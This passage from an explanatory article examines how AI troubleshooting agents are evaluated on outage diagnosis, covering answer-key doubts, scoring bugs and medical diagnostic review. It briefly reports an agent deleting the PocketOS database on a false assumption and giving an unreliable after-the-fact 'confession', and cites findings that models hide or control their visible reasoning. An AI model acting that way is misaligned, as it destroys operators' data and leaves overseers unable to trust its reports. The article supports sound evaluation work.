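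GPT-5 may have had some grounds for a correct diagnosis even when its evidence was incomplete. The researchers examined 100 correct but incomplete investigations by three models. In 73, the agent stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. Such a message can be strong evidence, and stopping there may be reasonable if the repair is easy to undo. In 22, the evidence still fitted other causes, so the agent had to guess. In the other five, the agent had established the cause in a valid way that the annotators missed. The agents had a list of the possible kinds of fault, which makes guessing easier than it would be in a real outage.

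The harness a model runs in can make its investigations more complete. When GLM-5.1 ran in a simple agent, it collected all the evidence in 38 per cent of TrainTicket failures and got 55 per cent of diagnoses right. In the coding harness Codex, it collected all the evidence in 81 per cent of failures and got 67 per cent of diagnoses right, though it processed about 60 per cent more text.

Other researchers have found similar gaps. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study that calls a coding agent's undeserved success a "Lucky Pass". Lu and colleagues cite OpenRCA 2.0, in which agents correctly named a faulty service 76 per cent of the time but followed a verified path from fault to symptom only 61.5 per cent of the time. Lu's team also built a program that checks an agent's evidence and diagnosis. It raised accuracy in every set-up they tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, so checking evidence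 can prevent errors as well as expose lucky answers.

### A symptom created by the test

An agent can also mislead itself with an incorrect query. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests whether it can connect to a service but enters the wrong port. The connection fails because the port is wrong, but the agent may treat the failure as a symptom of the outage and use it to support a wrong diagnosis.

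This mistake is harder to catch than an invented log entry, because the failed connection is real and appears in the record. A reviewer has to see the exact query and compare its port with the one the service uses. A harness could do this automatically by looking up the correct port before it runs the test. Doctors have the same problem when a blood pressure cuff is too small for the patient's arm, which makes the reading too high.

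### When the answer key is in doubt

Any accuracy score depends on the answer key. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* argues that agents can't derive some of OpenRCA's answers from the data they receive. It gives three examples from the bank failures:

- The key blames high memory use on a database server from 14:57, but memory use was about 98 per cent before, during and after the failure.
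- The key blames heavy disk use on a web server. Thirteen components behaved abnormally, and many of them had more anomalies than that server.
- The key blames processor load on one component, but a second component showed almost the same pattern, and the first one's response time actually fell.

If Traversal is right about the memory case, an agent could find the correct answer only by guessing, and one that admitted it couldn't tell would get no credit. But Traversal sells a troubleshooting product that it says handles what OpenRCA leaves out. It also doesn't say how many of the 136 bank faults have this problem.

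Two outside researchers, at the company QpiAI, examined a different set of 70 faults from an online marketplace in OpenRCA (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026, *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*). The component named in the answer key behaved abnormally in 69 of them, so the data usually contained at least some sign of the labelled fault. But other components may have looked just as suspicious, and the researchers didn't test whether the labels were correct.

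Gopal and Krishnan found that OpenRCA's faults were often very close together. In 26 of the 70 cases, the half-hour of data given to the agent contained a second fault. This may explain a result on 78 faults from a sister system, where fully correct diagnoses rose from 11 to 19 after they removed an instruction to favour the component that went wrong first. That instruction is usually sensible, but they suspect that readings at the start of the half-hour were often still abnormal because of the previous fault. They ran the comparison only once and didn't test the explanation, but a benchmark with faults this close together could penalise a habit that helps in real outages.

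Some answer keys may instead be too easy to match. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) reports that in most cases in existing public datasets, the faulty service has the most prominent symptom. An agent can then score well by blaming whatever changed most, the same habit that led a cloud engineer to blame a healthy database.

Scoring can go wrong even with a perfect answer key. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, reran 16 diagnostic methods on three benchmarks. One benchmark supplied two versions of its data, and its program read a different version from the one its documentation described. This alone changed one method's score on a test shop from 0.96 to 0.58. Another method failed after a software update and returned the columns of its data in their original order, which looked like a normal ranking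 of suspected causes. None of the 23 papers that Hu and colleagues also examined had released enough individual results for others to check its comparisons.

Cloud-OpsBench avoids some of these problems. It includes only cases in which the fault was confirmed to have produced the intended failure and the saved results contain all the required evidence. But each case has only one fault, whereas real outages often have several causes.

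### Is there a root cause at all?

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Richard Cook, a doctor at the University of Chicago, objects to the idea of a root cause. He points out that hospitals, power grids and similar systems have many layers of protection, so a serious accident requires several small failures at once, each necessary but none sufficient alone. He concludes that singling out one of them reflects a need for something to blame rather than a technical understanding of the accident. The Kitchen Soap blog post *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applies his argument to software outages.

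The deleted PocketOS database is an example. The loss could be attributed to the agent's false assumption, the token's broad permissions or Railway's immediate deletion. If the answer key allowed only one of these causes, a diagnosis that named another would be marked wrong.

Cook's objection is weaker for benchmark faults. If an application worked until researchers changed one setting, it is reasonable to call that change the cause. In a real outage, engineers can ask whether the failure would have happened without each factor. The online shop's failure required both the leak and the cut in connections, so a complete diagnosis includes both, whichever one engineers fix first.

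Cook also argues that fixing the last step in an accident does little for safety, because the same combination of failures is very unlikely to recur. His argument seems more convincing for rare disasters than for everyday software failures, which often recur.

### How medicine reviews a diagnosis

Knowing how a case ended makes it hard to review the diagnosis fairly. This hindsight bias probably explains why experts in a study by Zwaan and colleagues (2017) saw about twice as many biases when the diagnosis seemed wrong.

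Hindsight also affects Cloud-OpsBench, because its annotators knew the fault when they decided which evidence mattered. If an agent sensibly checks for a crash before looking for a mismatch, the benchmark may count that check as inefficient because the program hadn't crashed. The benchmark is better at measuring whether an agent confirmed the true cause than whether it ruled out the alternatives.

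Whether a review counts a correct but unchecked diagnosis as an error also depends on its definition of diagnostic error. *Root cause analysis of cases involving diagnosis* (Graber, Castro and colleagues, 2024) lists four definitions. Gordon Schiff's covers any mistake in the diagnostic process, so it most clearly includes a doctor who skips an essential test and happens to be right.

For doubtful cases, Graber and colleagues recommend the Revised Safer Dx checklist, 12 questions that Hardeep Singh and colleagues developed to help reviewers decide whether a diagnostic error occurred. The questions give all reviewers the same points to consider, but knowing the outcome can still influence a reviewer's judgment.

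Hospitals usually begin reviewing an error within 72 hours, but Graber and colleagues want reviews of diagnostic errors to begin immediately if possible, because people's memories fade within days. They recommend that the doctors involved join the review team, and that interviewers ask them what they knew at the time, what they considered first, whether they considered anything else and how certain they were. They also say that a hospital deciding whether a case calls for discipline should judge the decisions made rather than how the patient fared.

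Graber and colleagues look for several factors that contribute to a missed diagnosis, including the patient's illness, the doctor's reasoning and the working conditions. They also suggest comparing the missed diagnosis with a similar case that doctors diagnosed quickly and correctly, to avoid studying only failures.

### Why doctors often don't find out

Many errors are never reviewed because the doctor doesn't learn about them. If the patient misdiagnosed with migraine had gone to another hospital after the seizure, doctors at the first hospital might never have heard about the seizure. Other patients recover despite a wrong diagnosis, or see a different doctor who corrects it without telling the first.

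According to Graber and colleagues, doctors tend to be overconfident in their decisions, and feedback helps them judge when to slow down or ask for help. Some health systems also check automatically for missed steps. Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, for example, monitors whether patients with blood in their stool get a follow-up examination.

An agent that starts each investigation in a new session won't learn how its last diagnosis turned out unless someone records the outcome. The online shop's harness could reopen an incident whenever the same alert returns within a month. That would catch some wrong diagnoses, but not those where the failure went away by itself.

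### What an incident record should keep

Reviewers can interview a doctor, but an agent's later explanation of what it did is unreliable, as the PocketOS "confession" showed. The reasoning a model writes during the investigation is more useful but may be incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

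Wang and colleagues therefore score the agent's queries and the results it received, not its account of its reasoning. This has limits too, because a query shows that the agent received a fact but not that it understood it. Qwen3-14B's many wrong diagnoses with complete evidence show how large that gap can be. A reviewer needs the agent's conclusion alongside the evidence, and a record like this one would provide both:

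| What to keep | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|
| The original alert and any theory that came with it | Whether an early suggestion misled the agent |
| Every query in full, with its time and raw result, including errors and empty results | Whether the agent checked the decisive fact and aimed its tests correctly |
| A copy of the telemetry from before and during the failure | What the agent could have found but didn't look for |
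| Each hypothesis, with the evidence for and against it, written before the repair | Whether the agent considered alternatives |
| The versions of the model, instructions and tools, and any past incidents the agent read | Whether a later change explains different results |
| The repair, its expected effect and what happened | Whether the prediction came true |
| All contributing causes, who confirmed them and any later correction | Whether the answer key deserves trust |

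Companies often delete old logs, so keeping a copy of the telemetry lets a reviewer later run queries that the agent never tried. Cloud-OpsBench needs less than 10 megabytes for each failure. A large company produces far more data, so it might save only the measurements and logs from the affected programs and those they depend on. That selection could leave out evidence of the real cause if the cause lies elsewhere.

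To limit hindsight bias, a team could give a reviewer only the part of the record from before the repair. The reviewer would judge whether the evidence justified the diagnosis and the action before learning what happened. A second reviewer should do the same separately, since even Volvo's two engineers often disagreed about which hypotheses were right.
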